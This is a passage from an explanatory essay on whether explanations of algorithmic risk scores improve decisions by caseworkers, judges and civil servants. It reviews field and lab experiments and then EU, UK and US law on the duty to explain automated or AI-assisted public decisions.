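H is the share of true cases a caseworker identifies, F is the share of false ones she wrongly accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose 100 jobseekers will stay unemployed and 100 will not. One caseworker identifies 60 of the first group and wrongly includes 10 of the second. Another identifies 90 and wrongly includes 40. Both are right about 150 people and both have a d′ of about 1.5, but c is about 0.5 for the first caseworker and −0.5 for the second. The second misses 10 people who need help instead of 40, but gives places to 40 people who don't need them instead of 10. If a recommendation moves the whole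 office from one pattern to the other, a report on accuracy will not show the change.

### Showing the system's confidence

The quickest of these designs to use adds only a percentage, which the caseworker can read in seconds. If the percentage is reliable, she can use it to decide where to spend her time. A score of 66% is barely above the office's threshold of 65%, so that recommendation deserves more scrutiny than one based on a score of 95%.

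Cohen and colleagues used 20 students' answers to their visual puzzles to calculate how often a rule of this kind would have been right, but did not test the rule in use. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the same students when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves.

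Seeing the model's probabilities did not help people on the law school questions, and the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. The model stated these probabilities when the researchers asked for them, and nobody had adjusted them to match how often it was right. People may still follow such figures. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

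Before showing caseworkers its model's percentages, an office should therefore compare them with what happened to past jobseekers. Even accurate percentages are based only on the model's data, so a caseworker who saves her questions for borderline cases may never learn that a man who scored 95% has signed a contract.

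## What happens when public officials use explained recommendations?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. A public official such as an employment counsellor has opinions about which jobseekers find work, and must follow her office's rules on disagreeing with the system. Either could change how an explanation affects her decisions.

### An experiment in six job centres

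A public employment service in the European Union required its counsellors to rate every new jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers gave counsellors in six of its job centres a new scoring model to help them. Two papers report different results from this experiment: *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) and *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024).

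The model used 95 facts, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre, and returned a risk score and a rating. In three of the centres, 77 counsellors saw only the score and rating. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the six facts that mattered most according to SHAP. For a high rating, these were the facts that raised the score most, and for a low rating, the ones that lowered it most. For a medium rating, counsellors saw three of each.

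The counsellor then kept the model's rating or replaced it with her own, and stated her confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on which jobseekers had become long-term unemployed. The counsellors never learned how accurate they had been.

The experiment therefore compared explained with unexplained advice, among officials making decisions about real jobseekers.

### When the list contradicts the counsellor

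Wan and colleagues inferred counsellors' beliefs from their actions. In the centres without explanations, counsellors tended to lower the model's rating for jobseekers with a college education, whereas the model tended to rate these jobseekers as higher risks than otherwise similar ones. A list that gave college education as a reason for a high rating therefore showed counsellors this disagreement directly.

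The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six facts, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them. The gap was 10.4 points wider, about 14 points in total, when college education was included.

The next table, calculated from the published estimates, groups the cases by what the counsellor did with the high rating. It shows how much higher or lower accuracy and confidence were with the list than without it.

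| What the counsellor did | College education on the list? | Accuracy, in percentage points | Confidence, on the scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Lowered it | No | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Lowered it | Yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the damage came from counsellors who saw college education on the list and overruled the model. Those who saw it and kept the model's rating felt more confident than they would have without the list, but their accuracy did not improve.

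Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to the reason they disagreed with and away from the others. Suppose a woman with a degree registers after eight months out of work, and the model rates her risk as high. The counsellor sees "college education" among the reasons, thinks this is absurd because graduates find jobs, and lowers the rating. Without the list, the counsellor might have thought more about the eight months. This is plausible, but the researchers had no record of what counsellors paid attention to. They also inferred from the pattern of changed ratings that counsellors shared a belief, without asking them.

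The 3.5-point loss could also partly reflect differences between the job centres, because the researchers randomised six centres rather than 156 counsellors. Counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, experience and gender, but they saw different numbers of people each month. The extra 10.4 points are more reliable, because they come from comparing cases where the list included college education with cases where it did not, within each group of centres. The rows of the table are weaker evidence, because counsellors chose whether to keep the rating after seeing the list.

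The timing may also have mattered, because much of these jobseekers' first year without work fell in the pandemic, when optimism about anyone's prospects was more likely to be wrong. Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict between counsellor and model could improve decisions if the counsellor had information that the model lacked. They add that an organisation can't tell beforehand whether such a conflict will make decisions better or worse.

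The counsellors seem to have rejected good advice because the reason given for it looked wrong to them. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, sensible-looking explanations persuaded people to accept wrong advice.

### When the list agrees with the counsellor

In their 2022 paper on confidence, Wan and colleagues identified the seven facts that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, including age, previous long-term unemployment and whether the jobseeker received a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of these were among the six facts from SHAP.

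When none appeared, counsellors who saw the list were 0.25 points less confident than counsellors who didn't. When four or more appeared, they were about 0.03 points more confident. Wan and colleagues call this 0.28 difference confirmation bias, because counsellors seemed to take the list as support for what they already believed. The figures also fit a milder description, in which unfamiliar reasons made counsellors less sure and familiar ones left them about as sure as before. In a less extreme comparison, between lists with at least four of the seven facts and lists with two or fewer, the difference was only 0.03.

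The method is also somewhat circular because counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's. The seven facts may therefore partly describe patterns in the model's ratings rather than the counsellors' beliefs.

The 2022 paper raises a concern about fairness between jobseekers. Suppose the warehouse worker and a younger woman both have a 72% risk and one place is left. His list begins with his age, which the caseworker expects, and hers begins with her postcode, which the caseworker doesn't expect. The caseworker may give him the place because she feels surer about him, even though the model gives them the same risk. The paper does not test whether ratings made with more confidence were less accurate.

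Wan and colleagues recommend training counsellors in how the model generally works and where it goes wrong, and discouraging them from reading the list as real-world causes. They also want counsellors to learn what happened to past jobseekers, and auditors to examine the officials' decisions as well as the model. In the 2024 paper, they suggest telling counsellors *why* the model links a fact with higher risk. This might have helped in the case of college education, but the experiment didn't include any of these remedies.

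### Risk scores for defendants

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) simulated how American judges decide whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime before trial. The 559 participants were online workers, not judges, and received $2.40 for assessing 30 defendants from the COMPAS data on a scale from 0 to 10.

One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the score with an explanation, each of a different kind. Two groups got SHAP lists, which show how much each factor raised or lowered the score. One list was complete, and the other gave only the strongest factor in each direction. The other two groups got three counterfactuals, which are changes to the defendant's facts that would move the score across the line between high and lower risk. The varied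 version could change any of the model's six facts, and the restricted version could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

The researchers scored each forecast as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.91 if the person reoffends and 0.51 if not. The model's average score was 0.80.

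| What participants saw with the profile | Average score | Share of the gap between unaided people and the model that it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and complete SHAP list | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and strongest factors | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

No explanation significantly improved on showing the score alone. Somebody who answered 5 for every defendant would have scored 0.75, about the same as all these groups.

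The varied counterfactuals were the only explanations that helped when the model was wrong. An authority would want human oversight to help in those cases. But the benefit did not appear in the overall average, and it was one significant result among many tests, so I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

The profiles also included defendants' race, which the model did not use. Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points among those shown only the score and 0.59 among those shown varied counterfactuals. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would be racist and had lowered its scores for African-American defendants.

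*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes research on court records from Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made pretrial risk scores mandatory. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. They released more people at first, but this effect almost disappeared within a few years. A short online experiment could not have detected that decline, and its results could have been misleading about which defendants would benefit from human discretion.

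### Do civil servants defer to a score?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people respond to advice. They did not test explanations of the advice, but the third experiment had 1,345 civil servants as participants.

Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to end the contract of one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that human consultants had. In both versions, the score was supposedly 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

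| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed it when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The two groups of citizens treated algorithms and consultants about equally, while the civil servants were significantly less willing to follow an algorithm. This is evidence that people don't automatically defer to machines, at least when they make a single decision and see a written human assessment beside the score. It may also suggest that people give more weight to a few sentences about a person than to a number with an impressive accuracy figure, though the researchers did not set out to test that.

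In the second and third experiments, for half the participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to one common among people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent. Among citizens, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

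The evidence that people do this with *algorithms* is weaker than that summary implies. The figures were almost the same when the score came from an algorithm (11.6% and 10.6%). Nearly all of the difference came from the consultants' scores (12.9% and 6.2%). The contrast between algorithms and consultants was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish that the two differ. Still, it gives little direct support for selective adherence to algorithmic advice.

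The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, following the low score for 5.0% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of the Dutch ones. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm with nationality among its criteria to select families for fraud checks, and had wrongly accused thousands. Many participants mentioned the case unprompted. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, distrust of the algorithm was smaller and no longer significant.

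Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, but they accept that some officials may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey linked to the government. Either way, an office that measured its staff's reliance on a model before such a scandal could not assume the result would hold afterwards.

### What Swedish jobseekers were told

Sweden's employment service has used explained recommendations nationwide since 2021 to decide who may join a support programme called Prepare and Match. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* compares the reasons jobseekers received with how the system worked.

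A neural network trained on 1.1 million past records estimated each person's chance of finding work within six months. A second step combined that estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and placed them in one of three groups: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. The caseworker saw a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers got a letter, but those the agency refused received written reasons only if they asked.

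A letter offering a jobseeker a place explained that the agency had compared his information with statistics, and then named four factors. In one example, these were "your unemployment duration, your unemployment history, your city of residence, and working time". The letter did not include his recorded length of unemployment or whether living in that city had counted for or against him. He couldn't tell from the letter whether the agency had his details wrong.

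The list could also mislead. Unemployment duration came first in every letter, whatever its importance in the case. LIME chose the other factors, but it explained only the estimated chance of finding work, not the final grouping. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a man of 50 who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance of finding work. The system refuses him as too near to the job market because he has only just lost his job. LIME may well rank his age highly because it lowered his estimated chance. The letter would then wrongly list his age as a reason for thinking him near to a job.

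The agency also moved the boundaries between the three groups, partly to keep enrolment within its budget. A man could lose his place because of such a change, but his letter contained only facts about him.

The letter was written in the agency's voice and had a caseworker's signature, but software filled in the template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change the reasons. Caseworkers didn't find their own longer list very helpful either. Some called the system a black box, and one said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

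An example letter from another Swedish agency, the Social Insurance Agency, gives a better explanation. It sets out the rule for half disability compensation, then explains that the person can no longer receive it because they have worked 24 hours a week for more than three months. The reader can check the hours and dispute the conclusion drawn from them. However, the rule is simple, and applying it did not require an estimate from a neural network.

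### Are caseworkers right to overrule the system?

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied what happened when caseworkers at the Swedish service departed from the algorithm's recommendations in 2022. After jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting, the service assigned caseworkers more or less at random, so differences between caseworkers' results were unlikely to come from differences between the jobseekers they met.

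Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for work on their own. If caseworkers are good at spotting who needs help, most of this group should find jobs. Rambjer estimates that the share who did would have been 1.3 percentage points higher if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Departures from its recommendations also reduced employment overall.

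This result is discouraging for anyone who expects officials' judgment to improve on a model, but the caseworkers did have some judgment. They had to record a reason when they rejected a recommended programme. When the reason was that the jobseeker had good prospects, the people they chose found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction can't fully explain the result and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well.

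One of those aims may have concerned how places were divided between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers gave more places to natives. That made the allocation more even, but employment fell among natives and did not change among immigrants.

Rambjer's results show that officials who are free to overrule a system may, on average, overrule it in the wrong cases. Rambjer did not compare caseworkers with and without explanations, so the results can't show whether the ranked factors helped or did harm.

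### Room to disagree

The Swedish rules also made some disagreements with the system easier than others. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a caseworker who wanted to give someone a place against the system's advice had to contact a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions, and some caseworkers were reluctant to try. According to Rambjer, a caseworker who wanted to withhold a recommended programme had to record a reason. If both rules applied at the same time, caseworkers could overrule the system much more easily to deny help than to grant it.

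Suppose our office had a similar working group, each referral took the caseworker 30 minutes, and the group accepted one referral in five. Each successful correction would take her two and a half hours. A better explanation might give her something more convincing to send, such as a qualification missing from the record, but it would not give her the time or the authority to decide.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research on oversight focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected these working conditions. A study of the profiling tool in Polish job centres identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff can oversee such a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Authority to overrule, workload and training fit under these headings, but none of them appears on a caseworker's screen.

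The Polish tool also shows that a simple model isn't enough if its rules are kept secret. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a scoring system that sorted people into three profiles using 24 items, each worth 0 to 8 points. It resembles the points table that our caseworker could check on paper. But the authorities treated the scoring rules as confidential until a court ruled otherwise, so jobseekers could not see how their answers were scored.

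The law's designers intended the Polish tool to advise clerks, who would make the final decision, but many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. HIIG attributes these differences to institutions, skills and individual preferences.

Training might narrow these differences, but one session at the start is unlikely to be enough. Every counsellor in the experiment with six job centres attended a face-to-face presentation of the system, and explanations still made their ratings worse. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, points out that caseworkers must regularly adapt to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities also change. A new version may replace a model soon after caseworkers have learned its weak points.

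### What caseworkers and counsellors say they want

Researchers have also consulted prospective users of these systems. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface together with social counsellors, who help clients understand and challenge official decisions. They used an imagined decision from a system for detecting welfare fraud.

The counsellors most wanted information about the procedure and tools for testing how changes would affect the model's prediction. They also wanted explanations to be short and easy to understand, and to take account of how a client might feel on reading them. A list of factors meets only some of these needs. If the system has flagged a client for fraud, the counsellor needs to know why the score was high, who will review the case, and what to send them.

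*Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026) reports what caseworkers at a Finnish public institution said about language models. It breaks their decisions into smaller tasks and examines which ones a model could help with. That seems better than asking whether AI should advise on the decision as a whole. Our caseworker might welcome a summary of a long file but prefer to judge for herself whether a man seems ready for training.

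Such studies are a good guide to what staff will find usable, but not to whether they will decide better. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most groups rated their explanations between moderately and very useful on average, but people who found them more useful were no more accurate. Participants also could not judge their own accuracy. Staff surveyed about a new display could therefore be enthusiastic about it even if their decisions stayed the same or got worse.

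### From the laboratory to the office

The laboratory finding that carries over best to the public sector is that adding an explanation to a recommendation does little for average accuracy. Accuracy did not improve in the simulated pretrial decisions, and counsellors in the six job centres became less accurate when the model rated someone as high risk.

Laboratory findings about how far people follow advice apply less well to public offices. Participants in online experiments usually have no strong view about the case and can disagree with one click, whereas officials have views and their employers can make disagreement easy or exhausting. Many Polish clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while the Dutch civil servants mostly rejected the score. Rambjer also cites a randomised pilot in which caseworkers complied so poorly with a statistical tool's recommendations that the tool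 made no significant difference to employment. An office that relies only on laboratory research may prepare for staff to agree with the model too much, then find that they ignore it.

Results from one public service may not apply to another. Rambjer cites work by Grimon and Mills in which people and an algorithm together improved outcomes in social services, unlike in Swedish employment offices. In studies of real decisions, but not in laboratory studies, the help that follows a high rating can also make the rating look wrong.

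Green (2022) argues that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The service with six job centres would then have discovered during a trial that "college education" on the list misled counsellors, while it was still easy to change the list or explain that line to them.

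## What does the law require public authorities to explain?

Suppose the woman who scored 60%, just under the office's threshold, asks why the office refused her a place in intensive support. Administrative law may entitle her to reasons for the decision: the facts the office accepted, the rule it applied, and how these led to the refusal. Data protection and AI law may also entitle her to an explanation of the system, including which of her data it used and how.

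A letter can satisfy one duty and breach the other. "You have recent work experience and can look for a job without weekly support" gives a reason but doesn't mention the model. "You scored 60% and the threshold is 65%" explains the model's output but not why the office thinks people below the threshold can manage alone.

### Reasons for a decision

The duty to give reasons is much older than AI and varies from country to country. With some exceptions, Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. Where the authority has discretion, it should also state the considerations behind its choice.

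English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but fairness often requires them. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners reasons for departing from the minimum term that the judges had recommended. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004), it said that reasons can be short but must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main points in dispute.

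These rules apply whether or not a computer is used, and none of them mentions computers. A caseworker who followed the score could therefore leave it out of her letter. If the score had made the difference to the decision, her reasons would be incomplete and a court might find them inadequate, but the woman would first have to find out about the score.

### Access to "the logic involved"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A public authority will normally need such a law, which must include safeguards. Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

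For years, it was unclear how much information this meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, but the firm objected that the logic was a trade secret.

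An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had explained too little when it gave CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". The score also indicated very good credit, although the phone company had refused her for poor credit. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the firm had done enough, even though it had told her nothing new. CK went back to court, where an expert said the firm should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

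The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex.

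The judges wrote that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. But the judges did not require the court to accept it, so a counterfactual may not always be enough.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful. The Swedish letters to jobseekers could name the wrong factors, so they would probably fail this test if it applied to them. A SHAP list is harder to judge because it can divide the score correctly among the factors and still mislead the reader about how the model responds to age.

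CK also wanted to verify what the firm told her, but the judgment helps her less with that. She can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access. If the firm thinks the rest of the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. The judges therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. So the authority or a court may be able to check a disputed explanation even if the person who received it cannot.

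### When a person signs the decision

CK's right depended on the decision being automated. In the employment office, a caseworker signs every decision, so the office could argue that Article 22 never applies.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A German regional court, LG Bayreuth, applied this rule in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), even though another company formally made the decision. It added that if a company pays for a score, courts should presume that the score decisively influenced the decision unless someone proves otherwise.

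On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court reached the opposite result in a case about jobseekers, ruling that the employment service's scoring tool, which never went live, was compatible with the GDPR. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority to decide. They also had to document any disagreement with a jobseeker about the assessment and explain their reasoning, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The court distinguished the SCHUFA case because it considered the advisers' authority real. By the time of the ruling, the service had already had to delete the tool's data and had abandoned the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

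An adviser's formal authority to overrule a tool doesn't show whether she will use it. Polish clerks had that authority but treated their tool's advice as final. The Austrian tool never went live, so nobody could observe whether its users would have done the same. Swedish caseworkers needed a working group's approval to grant a place against their system's advice, and the group rarely gave it. A court that compared them with the Austrian advisers might well conclude that the Swedish system itself made the decisions to refuse a place.

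The right to an explanation can depend entirely on this distinction. Article 15 requires information about automated decisions and adds that people must get the logic "at least in those cases", which could suggest that they should sometimes get it in others. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), rejected a broader reading and held that the right requires an actual automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, not just the possibility of such effects. If other courts agree, a jobseeker whose caseworker makes a real decision has no right under Article 15 to know how the model calculated her score.

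### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision significantly affects a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

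Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a caseworker decides. It also combines the two kinds of duty by covering both the decision and the system. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may still be limited, since it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The restriction to high-risk systems is a real limit, but the overlap seems less important for AI-assisted decisions, where the GDPR right is weakest.

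Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include assessing who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, when public authorities use a system to do this. The office's model is probably covered by that entry, if intensive support is such a service.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, and override them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also tell people when a listed system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

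The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone some of these duties. For Annex III systems, the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation still applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, which the amendment leaves under the Act's general date.

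Article 86 has applied since August, but an office could argue that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation yet. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so the office might say that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. The right to an explanation probably applies already, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council also justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, but an office can tell a jobseeker what part a score played without a technical standard.

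The office's other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If this exemption includes Article 86, a jobseeker whose office introduced its model in 2025 might have to wait until then for the right to an explanation. The wording is broad enough to support this reading, although the amendment's preamble describes the exemption mainly as a way to let manufacturers keep selling existing products without new certification.

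### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules do not apply retroactively.

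Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, Article 22C requires the organisation to have safeguards. They must give the person information about the decision and let her:

- make representations about it;
- get a person at the organisation to intervene;
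- contest it.

The Act does not specify what the information must include. The UK's version of Article 15 still refers to the logic involved, but the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

Article 22B sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health. It forbids solely automated decisions that use such data unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision is based on a contract or a law and there is a substantial public interest. An office that let a language model decide from interview notes would soon face this restriction, since jobseekers often talk about their health.

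What the law requires therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated assessment of a person. Ministers can also make regulations that define particular cases as meaningful or not. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (March 2026). LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, warns against token reviews and advises that a competent person should carry out a real one in good time.

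The office could use its own records to help check whether its caseworkers meet this test. In the earlier example, the caseworker and the model would disagree in 41 cases out of 100 if they judged independently. If her decisions differ from the model's recommendations in only two of those cases, she is not deciding by her own assessment alone. She may have good reason to trust the model, but the office would find it harder to say that she made the decisions rather than the model.

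If the official's involvement is meaningful, Article 22C does not apply, even if the AI had a material influence on the outcome. Samiul Huq points out this gap in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog. The gap is understandable, because a jobseeker with a real human decision-maker can already put her case to somebody. But she still can't use Article 22C to learn what the model contributed, and officials who are free to overrule a model don't reliably overrule its mistakes.

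LOTI points out that decisions outside these rules will often still be subject to human review and transparency duties under wider data protection law or other public sector rules.

### The duty to inquire

A public authority remains legally responsible even when an official makes the decision, so it must have a sufficient basis for relying on the system. Huq draws this requirement from an administrative law case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a dispute about grammar schools.

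A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. It had little time to select pupils for the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

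Huq argues that the same duty applies to officials who use AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must investigate depends on the statute and how heavily it relies on the system. For our office, this would mean asking whether the model works for local jobseekers and how often it is wrong, neither of which an explanation of a single score can establish.

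But courts rarely find a breach. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. However, in *Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019), the Court of Appeal repeated that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. An office that distributes scarce places largely as it sees fit should therefore need good information.

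Legal scholars disagree about whether this standard is strict enough for AI. According to Huq, Paul Craig questions whether it is, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the present standard can work, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision.

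Three versions of our office show how much room this leaves:

- The office compared the model's predictions with what happened to last year's jobseekers, but did not look separately at people with foreign certificates. A court would probably accept this, although the extra check would have been sensible.
- The office relied on the supplier's brochure, checked nothing, and told caseworkers to follow the score in nearly every case. Huq's argument is much stronger here.
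- Jobseekers complained that the software recorded their certificates as "none", and the office went on using the scores without looking into it. It would be hard to call this reasonable.

Huq's approach can therefore catch an authority that made no serious inquiry, but is less likely to catch one whose inquiry was mediocre. The jobseeker also has to know that the office used a model and what the office did to check it, but the office holds that information.

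Equality law offers a more direct way to challenge some errors. British public authorities have a statutory duty to consider how their policies affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered the use of facial recognition by a police force that had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges understood why the manufacturer wanted to keep its data confidential, but the force still had to meet its own duty. The same duty might help jobseekers with foreign certificates, since the software's mistake is likely to disadvantage people by national origin, but it would not help warehouse workers if the model were simply bad at predicting their prospects.

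### The United States and Australia

People who challenge scores in the United States have often relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the COMPAS score used at his sentencing because its developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

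The ruling did limit how judges may use scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including that the weighting of its factors is secret and that there are doubts about how it treats minorities. But the ruling does not require anyone to explain how the system produced the score.

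Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district could dismiss them over low scores from a private company's secret formula, which estimated their effect on pupils' test results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores, and the parties then settled. The judge thought that the company could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice instead let a court or regulator see the secret information.

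In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho examined a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and found it so unreliable that it violated due process. Huq wants authorities to make a similar inquiry themselves. But due process protects only interests the law recognises, such as a benefit someone is entitled to, so a jobseeker who wanted one of a few discretionary places would probably have no claim.

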